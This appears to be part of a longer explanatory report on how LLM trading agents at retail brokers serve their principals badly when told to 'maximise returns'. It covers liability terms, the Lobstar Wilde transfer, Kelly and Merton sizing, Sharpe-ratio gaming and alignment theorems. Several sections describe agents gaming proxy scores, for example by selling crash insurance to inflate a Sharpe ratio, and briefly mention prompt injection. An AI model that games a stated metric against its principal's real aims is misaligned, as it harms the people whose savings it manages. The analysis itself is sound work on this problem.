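# Misspecified objectives in autonomous agents that manage a person's money

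## What money-managing agents are and what it means for their objective to be wrong

A money-managing agent is a computer program that invests, trades or moves money for a person and decides which transactions to make. In the products that brokers introduced in 2026, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) makes the decisions, and software connects it to a brokerage account. Similar agents run on crypto wallets. The person writes an instruction in ordinary language. A standing order to buy $100 of an index fund every month leaves nothing to decide, but an agent told to "grow my savings" has to decide almost everything, including which assets to hold, how much of each, when to trade, and how much risk to take.

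The principal is the person whose money the agent manages and whose interests it should serve. The principal's underlying aims are everything they want from the money, including things they never said, such as that it should pay the deposit on a flat in two years. The stated objective is the goal as the agent receives it, in words, settings or a numerical score. The mandate is the agent's standing instruction, made up of the stated objective and its limits ("grow my savings, shares only, no order above $500"). An agent can let its principal down by departing from the mandate, or by following it exactly when the stated objective is wrong.

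### One decision cycle

The US brokerage Robinhood tested its own agent on employees before it offered one to the public. The *AI Agent Agreement*, which contains the terms for that test, describes four parts of the agent: a language model from an outside developer, tools that connect the model to the trading system, ready-made skills, and a memory drawn from the account and from earlier conversations. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and the details of the call. The software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

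Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample instruction to buy $100 of a certain share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. A cycle under that mandate starts with a schedule, a market event or a message from the principal. The software gives the model the mandate and the contents of the memory, and the model then calls tools to get data. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the ten tools in the first version of the service, including one that returns the value of the portfolio and the cash available to spend, one that returns the open positions and what they cost, and one that returns the current prices of up to 20 shares. If the price has fallen by 2.4%, the model can call a tool that simulates the order and returns any warnings, and then the tool that places it. If the principal has asked to approve trades, the order waits for confirmation. Otherwise it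 goes straight to the broker, whose systems accept or reject it. A completed trade changes the account, and the next cycle starts from that new state.

In the employee test, an automation could run as often as every minute, or up to 390 cycles in a normal six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. With approvals off, it could keep placing trades until the user paused or deleted it, and pausing it did not reverse orders that Robinhood had already received. In each cycle the model has only the mandate, the memory and the tool results, so if an important fact about the principal or the account is in none of these, the model decides without it.

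The 2% rule leaves the model few decisions. In another of Robinhood's sample instructions, the customer asks the agent to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The model then decides which companies to buy, how much to invest in each and when to trade. When the service opened in May, The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* remarked that "Just make money" was not yet among the examples, but nothing in the mechanism prevents a customer from typing it.

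### What retail customers can use

Public, a US brokerage app, began rolling out its Agents feature in March 2026 and opened it to all users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We're Excited for in 2027*. Moomoo introduced agentic trading in April. In May, Robinhood began letting customers connect an agent of their choice through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models use outside services. Webull and Coinbase offer similar connections, and SoFi offers Composer, which lets customers set trading rules in advance and test them on past prices. Interactive Brokers and Cash App have simpler agents that set up single trades but cannot run a continuing strategy.

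These connections required some technical skill. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside its ordinary app. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and picks a model. By default the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. The company also promised "Loops", standing instructions that the agent carries out repeatedly, day and night. It is unclear how many people have the product. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, while Robinhood described the agents in its announcement as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers".

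Robinhood counted over 150,000 agentic accounts in late September and said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts described these uses as transactions, but looking up a price also counts as a use. At that rate, most uses were presumably requests for information. A later guide from Finder, a comparison site, gives totals of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading since the launch, or roughly $8,000 per account. By then agents could trade options and crypto as well as shares.

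A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times describes customers such as Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father who runs several Claude agents from a laptop. One scans the market for promising shares, one checks the open positions before the close, and one writes a weekly report. In the same article, Moomoo's US chief executive, whose company has a product to sell, forecast that agents could account for some 20% of the firm's trading volume by the end of the year.

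### Who bears the loss

Robinhood tells its customers, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents." Finder compared the public disclosures of five platforms and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Product | Where the loss falls | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Customer assumes all risk; Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit connected agents | Separate account; a notification for every trade; customer can disconnect the agent |
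| Public Agents | Customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and checks the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer makes the final decision on every trade and bears the risk of any departure from the strategy's logic | Customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Customer takes full responsibility | Separate sub-account; caps on capital and trade size; limits on assets |
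| Coinbase Advisor | Customer takes full responsibility, although the adviser is a registered fiduciary | Customer approves every action |
| Webull MCP Server | Customer alone verifies orders and monitors positions; Webull accepts no liability for automated decisions | Connects to the main account; Finder found no mention of a separate one |

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. M1, another US platform, also bills its AI adviser as a fiduciary, according to NerdWallet. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or the results of bad advice.

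It is unclear whether these terms would hold in every dispute. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it likens acting on the agent's suggestions to acting on something from the internet or from a friend. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, holds that existing duties already apply. Its chief information officer said in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. In June, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for its view of agentic trading at retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Finder knew of no public reply when it published its comparison. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official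 Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reported that the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers in October not to wait for guidance that might come "too limited and too late".

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) went somewhat further in November, when it published guidance on agents that move money or make investment decisions. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, some of these products may need authorisation, and a regulated firm stays responsible for compliance even when an outside supplier built the system. In consumer research for the FCA's *The Mills Review*, around 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to recourse would not apply.

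Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller firms have proposed a private remedy called the Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* An agent's provider would post collateral before handling a user's funds, and an underwriter could charge a premium and reimburse the user if the agent failed. Such a scheme needs a rule for what counts as failure. A trade that contradicts the customer's instruction is easy to identify, since Robinhood's support staff, for instance, can compare the instruction with what the agent did. But if the agent followed a poor instruction, that comparison will show nothing wrong.

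### Return, volatility, leverage and drawdown

We need four financial terms to describe what a poor instruction does to an account. Return is the gain or loss over a period as a percentage of the starting amount. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. For monthly returns, this is roughly how far a typical month's return is from the average. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the principal's own money behind it. Drawdown is the fall in the account's value from its highest point to a later low.

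Suppose a principal has $10,000 in a fund that gains 10% in the first month, loses 20% in the second, and gains 10% in each of the next two. A second principal invests in the same fund with a leverage of 2, which means she borrows as much as she owns and adjusts the loan each month to keep that proportion. For simplicity, the loan carries no interest.

| | No borrowing | Leverage of 2 |
|---|---|---|
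| Start | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After month 1 (fund +10%) | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| After month 2 (fund −20%) | $8,800 | $7,200 |
| After month 3 (fund +10%) | $9,680 | $8,640 |
| After month 4 (fund +10%) | $10,648 | $10,368 |
| Return over four months | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Average monthly return | 2.5% | 5% |
| Monthly volatility | 15% | 30% |
| Largest drawdown | 20% | 40% |

Leverage doubled the average monthly return, the volatility and the largest drawdown. It also left the second principal with $280 less than the first, because each percentage gain after the bad month applied to a much smaller sum.

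### When the objective itself is wrong

An objective is misspecified when it differs from the principal's underlying aims in such a way that even pursuing it perfectly would serve the principal badly. The table provides a small example if the stated objective is the highest average monthly return. By that measure, the account with leverage is twice as good. A leverage of 3 is better still, averaging 7.5% a month, but it leaves the principal with $8,788, a loss of 12%. At a leverage of 5, the account loses everything in the second month. The agent has followed its instruction at every step, but the principal has less money at the end, when they presumably wanted more.

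According to The Decoder's summary, FINRA warned in its oversight report for 2026 that poorly tuned reward functions could push agents towards decisions that hurt investors or markets. A reward function is a formula that scores an agent's behaviour. Retail customers more often state their objective in a sentence than a formula, but the sentence can be wrong in the same way.

Agents also lose money for reasons unrelated to the objective. An agent makes an execution error when it tries to make the right transaction but carries out a different one. In Lichtenberg's hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent misreads the parameters and places a leveraged bet. An agent with poor skill pursues the right goal with bad judgement, for example by buying a share based on a careless forecast. A loss alone does not prove poor skill, since a sound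 decision can turn out badly. In outside manipulation, somebody else steers the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

One way to tell a misspecified objective from other causes of failure is to consider whether the problem would get better or worse if a more capable agent pursued the same stated objective. A more capable agent makes fewer execution errors and fewer careless forecasts. It should also be harder to manipulate, although this is less certain because attackers can use better models too. But a problem caused by a misspecified objective persists or gets worse. For example, a more capable agent told to raise the average monthly return will find more ways to borrow.

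The test works only if "more capable" means better at achieving the objective as stated. A stronger language model may also be better at guessing what the principal had in mind, and might ask when the money will be needed before it buys anything. That would help the principal by replacing the stated objective with a better one, but the original instruction would still be wrong. A single loss can also result from both a wrong objective and poor execution, in which case a more capable agent would fix only the execution.

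A profitable agent can still have the wrong objective. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor in the Hindustan Times article, said that his agent's options strategy had helped to take an account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, and he was pleased with the 167% return. The same strategy could be badly wrong for someone who needed the $3,000 for rent, even if it earned the same return.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

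The best-known accident with such an agent shows how easily the categories are confused. On 22 February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a crypto-trading bot with an account on X, tried to send a stranger a tip of about $300 and instead sent its entire holding of a token. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the loss to a misinterpreted request for a donation, and Finder calls it a misread instruction. Both descriptions would place the fault in how the agent understood the words.

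Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who made the bot, gives a different and much more detailed explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He says he gave the bot a wallet with $50,000 and told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers then created a token in its name, and one sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and giving it to people who begged in its replies.

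Then a session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. The software normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash did not trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session. The bot still had the files describing its personality and tools, but it no longer knew that it held 52 million tokens, because it had never written the figure down. Pash told it to read its old conversations, and from these it recovered its habit of giving but not what was in its wallet. When a man asked for 4 solana (about $320) to treat his uncle's tetanus, the bot bought roughly that amount of the token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for what it had just bought, and sent them.

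By the test, this was an execution error, because a more capable agent with the same instruction would have checked the balance first, or noticed that $300 could not buy 5% of the supply, and sent the tip at its intended size. Finder reports a different instruction, "make no mistakes", but that wording gives the same result. The error was also not outside manipulation in any important sense, because Pash found no exploit or prompt injection, and the story about the uncle may have prompted the gift but did not determine the amount.

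The size of the loss is less certain than its cause. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, the OECD entry at $441,000 and Finder at about $250,000. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* reports that the recipient sold the tokens within fifteen minutes for only around $40,000. The price was probably that low because there were too few buyers for so large a sale. The mistake also made the bot famous. Its post about the transfer had 600,000 impressions by the end of the day, and fees from the extra trading helped bring the wallet to over $300,000, by Pash's account. If Pash had told the bot to gain as much attention as possible, the same transfer would have been a case of misspecification, because giving everything away might have served that objective very well, and a more capable agent might have done it sooner and on purpose.

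## Why maximising returns is not what a person wants

In the four-month example above, leverage raised the average monthly return but left the principal with less money. The reason is easier to see in a repeated bet, because the gambler knows the exact odds.

### A favourable bet that ruins almost everyone

A gambler starts with $1,000 and bets on ten flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before each flip, she chooses what fraction of her money to stake. She gains the amount she staked if the coin lands heads and loses it if the coin lands tails.

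If she stakes everything every round, her money doubles with probability 0.6 and disappears with probability 0.4, so her expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 per round. After ten rounds the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Staking everything gives the highest expected growth, because staking a fraction f of her money gives a factor of 1 + 0.2f per round, which rises until f = 1. But she has money left only if she wins all ten rounds. The chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and she would then have just over $1 million.

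In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. After W wins in n rounds, the gambler has (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(n − W) times her starting money. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by an average of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction, f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The median result of ten rounds is six wins and four losses, which leaves a gambler who stakes 20% of her money each round with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22, times what she started with.

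| Stake in each round | Expected wealth (start = 1) | Median wealth | Chance of ending with less than the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 37% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 60% | 3.11 | 0.43 | 62% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

Larger stakes raise the gambler's expected wealth but lower her median wealth. If she stakes more than about 39% of her money on each bet, her wealth shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour.

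Some people who ask for maximum returns may mean fast growth, and so want the Kelly stake. But that stake still leaves a 37% chance of a loss after ten rounds, and each lost bet takes a fifth of the money. A more cautious gambler could stake 10% and accept a median of 1.16. The right stake depends on how much the gambler dislikes losing, so the odds of the coin alone don't determine it.

### How much to put in shares

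In a market, the equivalent of the stake is the share of a person's money that is in risky assets. The economist Robert Merton published a rule for it in 1969. Write μ for the expected return on shares, r for the return on a safe asset, σ for the volatility of shares and γ for the person's risk aversion. In a simplified version, the person picks the share w that makes the expected return, minus a penalty for risk, as large as possible:

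r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

The slope is zero where (μ − r) = γσ²w, so the best share is

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 18%. For γ = 1, the rule puts 0.05/0.0324, or about 154%, of the person's wealth in shares, so they borrow 54 cents for every dollar of their own. This is the Kelly stake for a market with continuous trading. For γ = 4, the rule puts about 39% in shares and the rest in the safe asset.

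Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives a usual range of 0.2 to 10 for γ, although most of the studies he lists found typical values between 1 and 3. Over the full range, Merton's rule would put anything from 15% to 772% of a person's money in shares. That percentage also depends on the assumed market. Rácz reports that other researchers matched a γ of 2 to 4 with a leverage of 1.75 to 0.75, about twice what the figures here imply, so they must have assumed a higher premium or less volatile shares.

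For an agent told only to maximise returns, γ is in effect zero, so the penalty disappears and w grows without limit. The agent borrows as much as the broker allows and buys whatever it expects to rise most. Merton's rule rests on strong assumptions (constant μ, r and σ, no trading costs, and a γ that doesn't change with wealth), but this conclusion doesn't depend on any of them. It holds whenever some asset's expected return is above the cost of borrowing and the objective contains only returns.

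### A deposit due in a year

Even a correct γ leaves out what the money is for. Suppose a principal has $50,000 and needs $40,000 in a year for a house deposit. The safe asset pays 4%, and shares have an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 18%. The principal can borrow at the safe rate, and returns are roughly normal.

The principal misses the deposit if the account loses more than 20%. With a stock share of 200%, the expected return is 4% + 2 × 5% = 14% and the volatility is 36%. A loss of 20% is 34 percentage points, or 0.94 standard deviations, below the expected return. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a larger loss is about 17%.

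| Share in stocks | Expected return | Expected balance | Fall in stocks that would cost the principal the deposit | Chance of missing the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 14% | $57,000 | 8% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% | $54,500 | 20% | 5% |
| 39% | 6% | $53,000 | 58% | 0.01% |

A return maximiser picks 200%, or more if the broker permits it. Compared with the 39% portfolio, this adds about $4,000 to the expected balance but raises the risk to the house from negligible to about one in six. The true risks are probably higher than those in the table, since large falls are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution. Margin loans also cost more than the safe rate, and a broker can force a sale during the year if the account falls too far.

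The principal can plan around the purpose of the money without using γ. They can put $38,462 in the safe asset, which grows to $40,000, and invest the other $11,538 in shares. This plan puts 23% of the money in shares, has an expected return of about 5.2%, and covers the deposit even if the shares become worthless.

If the principal needed $60,000 instead, caution would be the wrong policy, because the account would have to gain 20% in the year. The chance of that is about 43% with 200% of the account in stocks, 27% with 100% and only 2% with 39%. A person who could buy the house with $60,000 and had no use for any smaller sum might reasonably want to borrow to invest. The two goals call for opposite portfolios, even though the savings, the market and the instruction to "maximise returns" are the same.

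An objective of maximising returns can also leave out tax and access to cash. The US taxes profits on shares held for a year or less as ordinary income, and profits on longer holdings at lower rates. For a person who pays 24% on short-term gains and 15% on long-term ones, an agent that makes 10% by frequent trading earns 7.6% after tax, while one that makes 9% on a fund held for just over a year earns 7.65%. Some deposits and crypto products pay more because the owner can't withdraw for months, and a return maximiser will accept the lock-up even if the money is the principal's only reserve for a broken boiler.

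A person's job is also part of their finances. An engineer at a chip company who asks an agent for shares in the AI supply chain could lose her salary and her savings in the same month. Someone who refuses to own tobacco companies still won't want them if their shares become cheap. The principal could add requirements like these to the mandate, for instance by asking for returns after tax or excluding tobacco, but only if they think of them.

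"Maximise returns" is nearly right only when the account is a small part of what the person owns. Someone with $200,000 in savings who gives an agent $500 can lose all of it without changing any plans, and with so little at stake they should care mostly about the expected gain. The objective gets worse as the account's share of their wealth grows, and the agent cannot work out that share unless somebody gives it the size of their other savings.

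### Why a risk-adjusted score does not repair the objective

A careful person might instead ask for the best risk-adjusted return. The most common measure is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe developed in 1966. It is the average return above the safe rate, divided by the volatility.

Maximising the Sharpe ratio doesn't help with the deposit. The three portfolios in the table earn 10, 5 and about 2 points above the safe rate, with volatilities of 36%, 18% and 7%, so all three have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.28. Leverage doesn't change the ratio because it multiplies excess return and volatility equally. An agent that maximises the ratio is therefore indifferent between a 17% chance of missing the deposit and a 0.01% chance.

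An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio without any skill by selling insurance against crashes, usually as put options. A put option pays its owner if a price falls below an agreed level. The seller collects a premium and pays out only after a large fall. Suppose this strategy earns 1% a month above the safe rate in normal months but loses 50% in a crash, and a crash comes in 2% of months. The expected gain relative to the safe rate is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 50%, or −0.02% a month, so on average the strategy earns less than the safe rate even before fees. But the chance of three years without a crash is 0.98³⁶, or 48%. In that case the principal sees 36 identical monthly gains, and the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite because there is no volatility. Rácz describes the same result for a fund manager who sells a one-month option that expires worthless and keeps everything else in safe assets.

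A longer record would reveal that this strategy's true Sharpe ratio is around zero. But selling options can also raise the true ratio. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) calculated how far a manager with no forecasting ability could raise it. In their example, an index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, the safe rate is 5%, and the index's Sharpe ratio is 0.631. The manager holds the index and sells call options, which pay their owners if the index rises above an agreed level. Selling 0.843 calls per unit of the index, at a level about 1% above its current price, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 2.58 puts, which pay if the index falls below an agreed level, at 12% below the current price and 0.77 calls at 12% above it raises the ratio to 0.743. No combination of options could raise it above 0.748.

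Selling the calls gives up the largest gains, which count as volatility and so lower the ratio. Selling the puts brings in steady premiums in exchange for very large losses in very bad years. If the index falls by about 37% over the year, this portfolio is worth nothing according to the formula for its final value, while someone who held only the index would still have about 63% of their money. The S&P 500 fell by more than 38% in 2008.

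An improvement in the Sharpe ratio from 0.631 to 0.743 is modest, and Goetzmann and colleagues derived it for a market with textbook option prices and no trading costs. Their other results suggest that the problem is broader. A manager who has had a bad start can improve the ratio for the whole period by increasing leverage, but most clients would want the opposite after a loss. The ratio can also understate real ability. The researchers imagined an analyst who always knew which firms in an industry would do better than the others, and who earned about 64% a year in a typical industry with no losing years. Her Sharpe ratio was not much more than 2.5 in some industries because her gains varied from year to year.

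Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Goetzmann and colleagues attribute part of that high ratio to the sale of put options on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

A trading agent can end up selling crash insurance without intending to deceive anyone. If it compares strategies on three calm years of past prices and picks the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, selling that insurance is likely to rank near the top. Robinhood's agents could trade options by late 2026, although a broker may still restrict which ones a customer can sell.

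An objective can also be misspecified by measuring performance over the wrong period. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* models a manager whose pay depends on the Sharpe ratio over a shorter period than the investor cares about. In its numerical experiments, the investor loses a significant amount even when the two periods are not very different. The mismatch is much larger when an agent optimises a monthly score for someone with a thirty-year pension.

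A better score exists. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found conditions under which a measure can resist this sort of gaming, and they showed that the measure must resemble the average of a power utility function over past returns. With monthly returns R and a monthly safe rate s, the version that Rácz gives comes to

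score = 12/(1 − γ) × ln( average of [(1 + R)/(1 + s)]^(1 − γ) )

The measure can be read as a yearly return above the safe rate, adjusted for risk. In the crash insurance example, with γ = 3, a record of 49 normal months and one crash scores about −24% a year, because raising a return to the power −2 gives heavy weight to a month in which half the money disappeared. A record with no crash scores +12%. The measure stops a manager without information from expecting a better score through tricks, but it can't count a loss that hasn't happened yet.

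It also requires a value of γ, which "maximise returns" doesn't specify. The principal has to supply it, and people find it hard to state their own attitude to risk. Even a correct value of γ gives the agent no information about the deposit.

### Contests reward variance

Ranking agents by return rewards them for taking risk, even when the risk doesn't raise their expected return. Suppose a person tries 20 agents for a month and gives her savings to the one with the highest return. None has any skill, and each has an expected return of zero and a monthly volatility of 5%. If their results are independent, each has a 5% chance of winning. If one agent triples its volatility to 15%, its chance of winning rises to about 27%, although its expected return is still zero. Its chance of losing more than 10% in the month also rises, from 2% to 25%, but a large loss is no worse for the agent than finishing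 second, because only the winner gets the savings.

If all 20 agents triple their volatility, each is back to a 5% chance of winning, but at three times the risk. The best of 20 such agents is expected to finish 1.87 standard deviations above the average, which is now about 28% in a month instead of 9%, and all of it is luck. A principal who picks the winner has probably picked one of the riskiest agents and learned little about its skill.

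The same selection happens when one person tests 20 versions of a prompt on past data and keeps the most profitable, or when a platform shows its customers a leaderboard of strategies. The principal's choice favours high variance even if no agent was trying to outrank the others. A longer trial reduces the problem because the effect of skill on total returns grows faster than the effect of luck, but with realistic amounts of skill the trial would have to last years.

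### Why a complete objective is so hard to write

Returns, Sharpe ratios and rankings all fail in a similar way, often summed up as Goodhart's law. As *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) words it, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A high Sharpe ratio is some evidence of skill when nobody is trying to raise it, but when investors use it to choose funds, sellers of crash insurance rise to the top. The law is a rule of thumb and can't be used to predict how much damage to expect or when.

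In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends heavily on the measured tasks, the employee shifts effort to them and neglects the rest, so a flat wage can be better than a bonus. The model assumes that the employee has limited energy and dislikes work. Neither is true of a software agent, but it has a limited amount of money to divide, and a dollar it puts in shares is no longer in the emergency reserve. The result therefore carries over, with the person's money in place of the employee's effort. It suggests that if nobody can measure the most important aims, it may be wise not to push hard on the one that is easy to measure.

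When an agent fails to serve its principal, economists usually trace the problem to conflicting interests and hidden information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this approach to groups of language models in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They use "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does, and argue that agents may have goals of their own and keep information from their supervisor. The agent that borrows against the house deposit can cause an agency loss even if it has no goal beyond its instruction and reports every trade.

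Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the principal's task of writing a better instruction to writing a complete contract, which would specify the right action and reward in every possible situation. Economists gave up on complete contracts long ago. People can't think of every situation, and thinking of more takes time and money. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for most of these reasons in the design of AI objectives, and conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument for language models, whose possible outputs are far too many to list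 and score.

Incomplete contracts between people mostly work because custom and law supply the missing terms. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a buyer orders 100 pounds of peas for $200. The contract doesn't mention rotten peas, but everybody understands that the buyer need not pay for them, and a court would agree. A human adviser whose client says "maximise returns" also works under professional duties and ordinary expectations, and will probably ask what the money is for. Less of this outside support is available with most retail agents, because their terms put the whole risk on the customer. The agent is left with whatever its language model learned in training about what people usually want.

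### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) tried to establish when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

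If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out provably ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5, none can fall below zero, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Maximising this objective raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1. In the version the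 researchers ran, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results can look encouraging.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually causes more harm than any chosen limit, whichever attributes the objective mentions. The first is that every state of the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or worse for the person than any chosen level. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

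The first theorem applies well to a small investor if the unmentioned aim competes with returns. Keeping a cash reserve does, because the money could earn more in shares, so the agent will reduce the reserve to zero unless the mandate sets a minimum. An ethical exclusion competes with returns only when the excluded companies look profitable, so an agent may avoid them for months by accident. The second theorem applies less well, because in an account without borrowing or short positions, the principal can't lose more than the deposit. Someone who has put all their savings in the account could still lose them all.

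Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine possible repairs. If the robot must keep every attribute the objective omits unchanged, any gain by the stated objective is a real gain. The person can also revise the objective at intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. This guarantees steady improvement if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

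### A theorem about very capable agents

Marklund and colleagues go further and ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that score only the outcome and ignore how the agent achieved it, which they call consequentialist. "Maximise returns" is one. In their model the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for a fixed objective. The objective must then contain at least

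D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the required level of performance lies above what one would get by optimising an arbitrary objective.

Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary objective gives about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs roughly 4 million bits. The words "maximise returns" take up 128 bits as plain text. If the objective contains too little information, the agent does worse than one that acts at random, because a random agent can't do anything very bad.

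This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is for a retail account. In the main version of the theorem, the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, but a principal who is happy with $52,000 will be about as happy with $52,100. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. What a language model learned about human wishes in training also counts towards the total, so it starts with far more than 128 bits. Marklund and colleagues also point out that a trained model isn't explicitly optimising such an objective when people use it, though they leave open whether it might behave as if it were. The theorem is therefore a warning about future agents with much greater power over their surroundings, but weak evidence about a program that buys shares with $8,000.

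Their third result, which is more relevant to small accounts, is that even an objective with very little information can be useful if something limits the agent's optimisation enough. In the proof, the limit is a penalty for moving away from a default strategy, and a small enough amount of optimisation beats the default. The theorem doesn't indicate how much is small enough.

### What account limits can and cannot do

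Brokers and principals limit agents, usually by capping borrowing and order size and restricting the types of asset. If an agent has no risk-aversion parameter γ, these limits determine how much risk it takes. US rules generally let customers borrow up to half the purchase price of shares, which allows a leverage of 2. In the deposit example, a return maximiser would go to this 200% limit. The principal would then have a 17% chance of losing the house because of a margin rule that doesn't take the house purchase into account.

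A ban on borrowing reduces the chance of missing the deposit to 5% if the agent can buy only the index. If it can also buy single companies, the ban may not help at all. Suppose one share has an expected return of 12% and a volatility of 50%. The share scores better than the index on the stated objective, so the agent puts the entire $50,000 in it. The chance of missing the deposit is then about 26%, which is worse than with the index and borrowed money. A cap on the size of each order would only slow the purchase.

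Limits that correspond to the formal repairs work better. A principal who keeps $38,462 in a safe account that the agent can't touch has protected the aim they didn't mention, and "maximise returns" is then a tolerable instruction for the other $11,538. A rule that holdings must stay close to a broad index fund resembles the penalty in the third theorem of Marklund and colleagues. Regularly revising the mandate is less reliable, because it works only when the account changes slowly between reviews. An agent that runs every minute goes through more than 8,000 cycles in a month of trading days, so for a principal who reviews the mandate monthly, the cap on how much the agent may change the account in that time matters more than the review.

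## How a person's aims are lost on the way to the instruction

An agent can get its objective from the principal's own words, from their past choices or questionnaire answers, or from terms the provider sets. Often it gets a mixture, and each source leaves out something the principal wants. For example, a mandate protects a house deposit only if somebody mentioned the deposit.

### What people write when they ask for help

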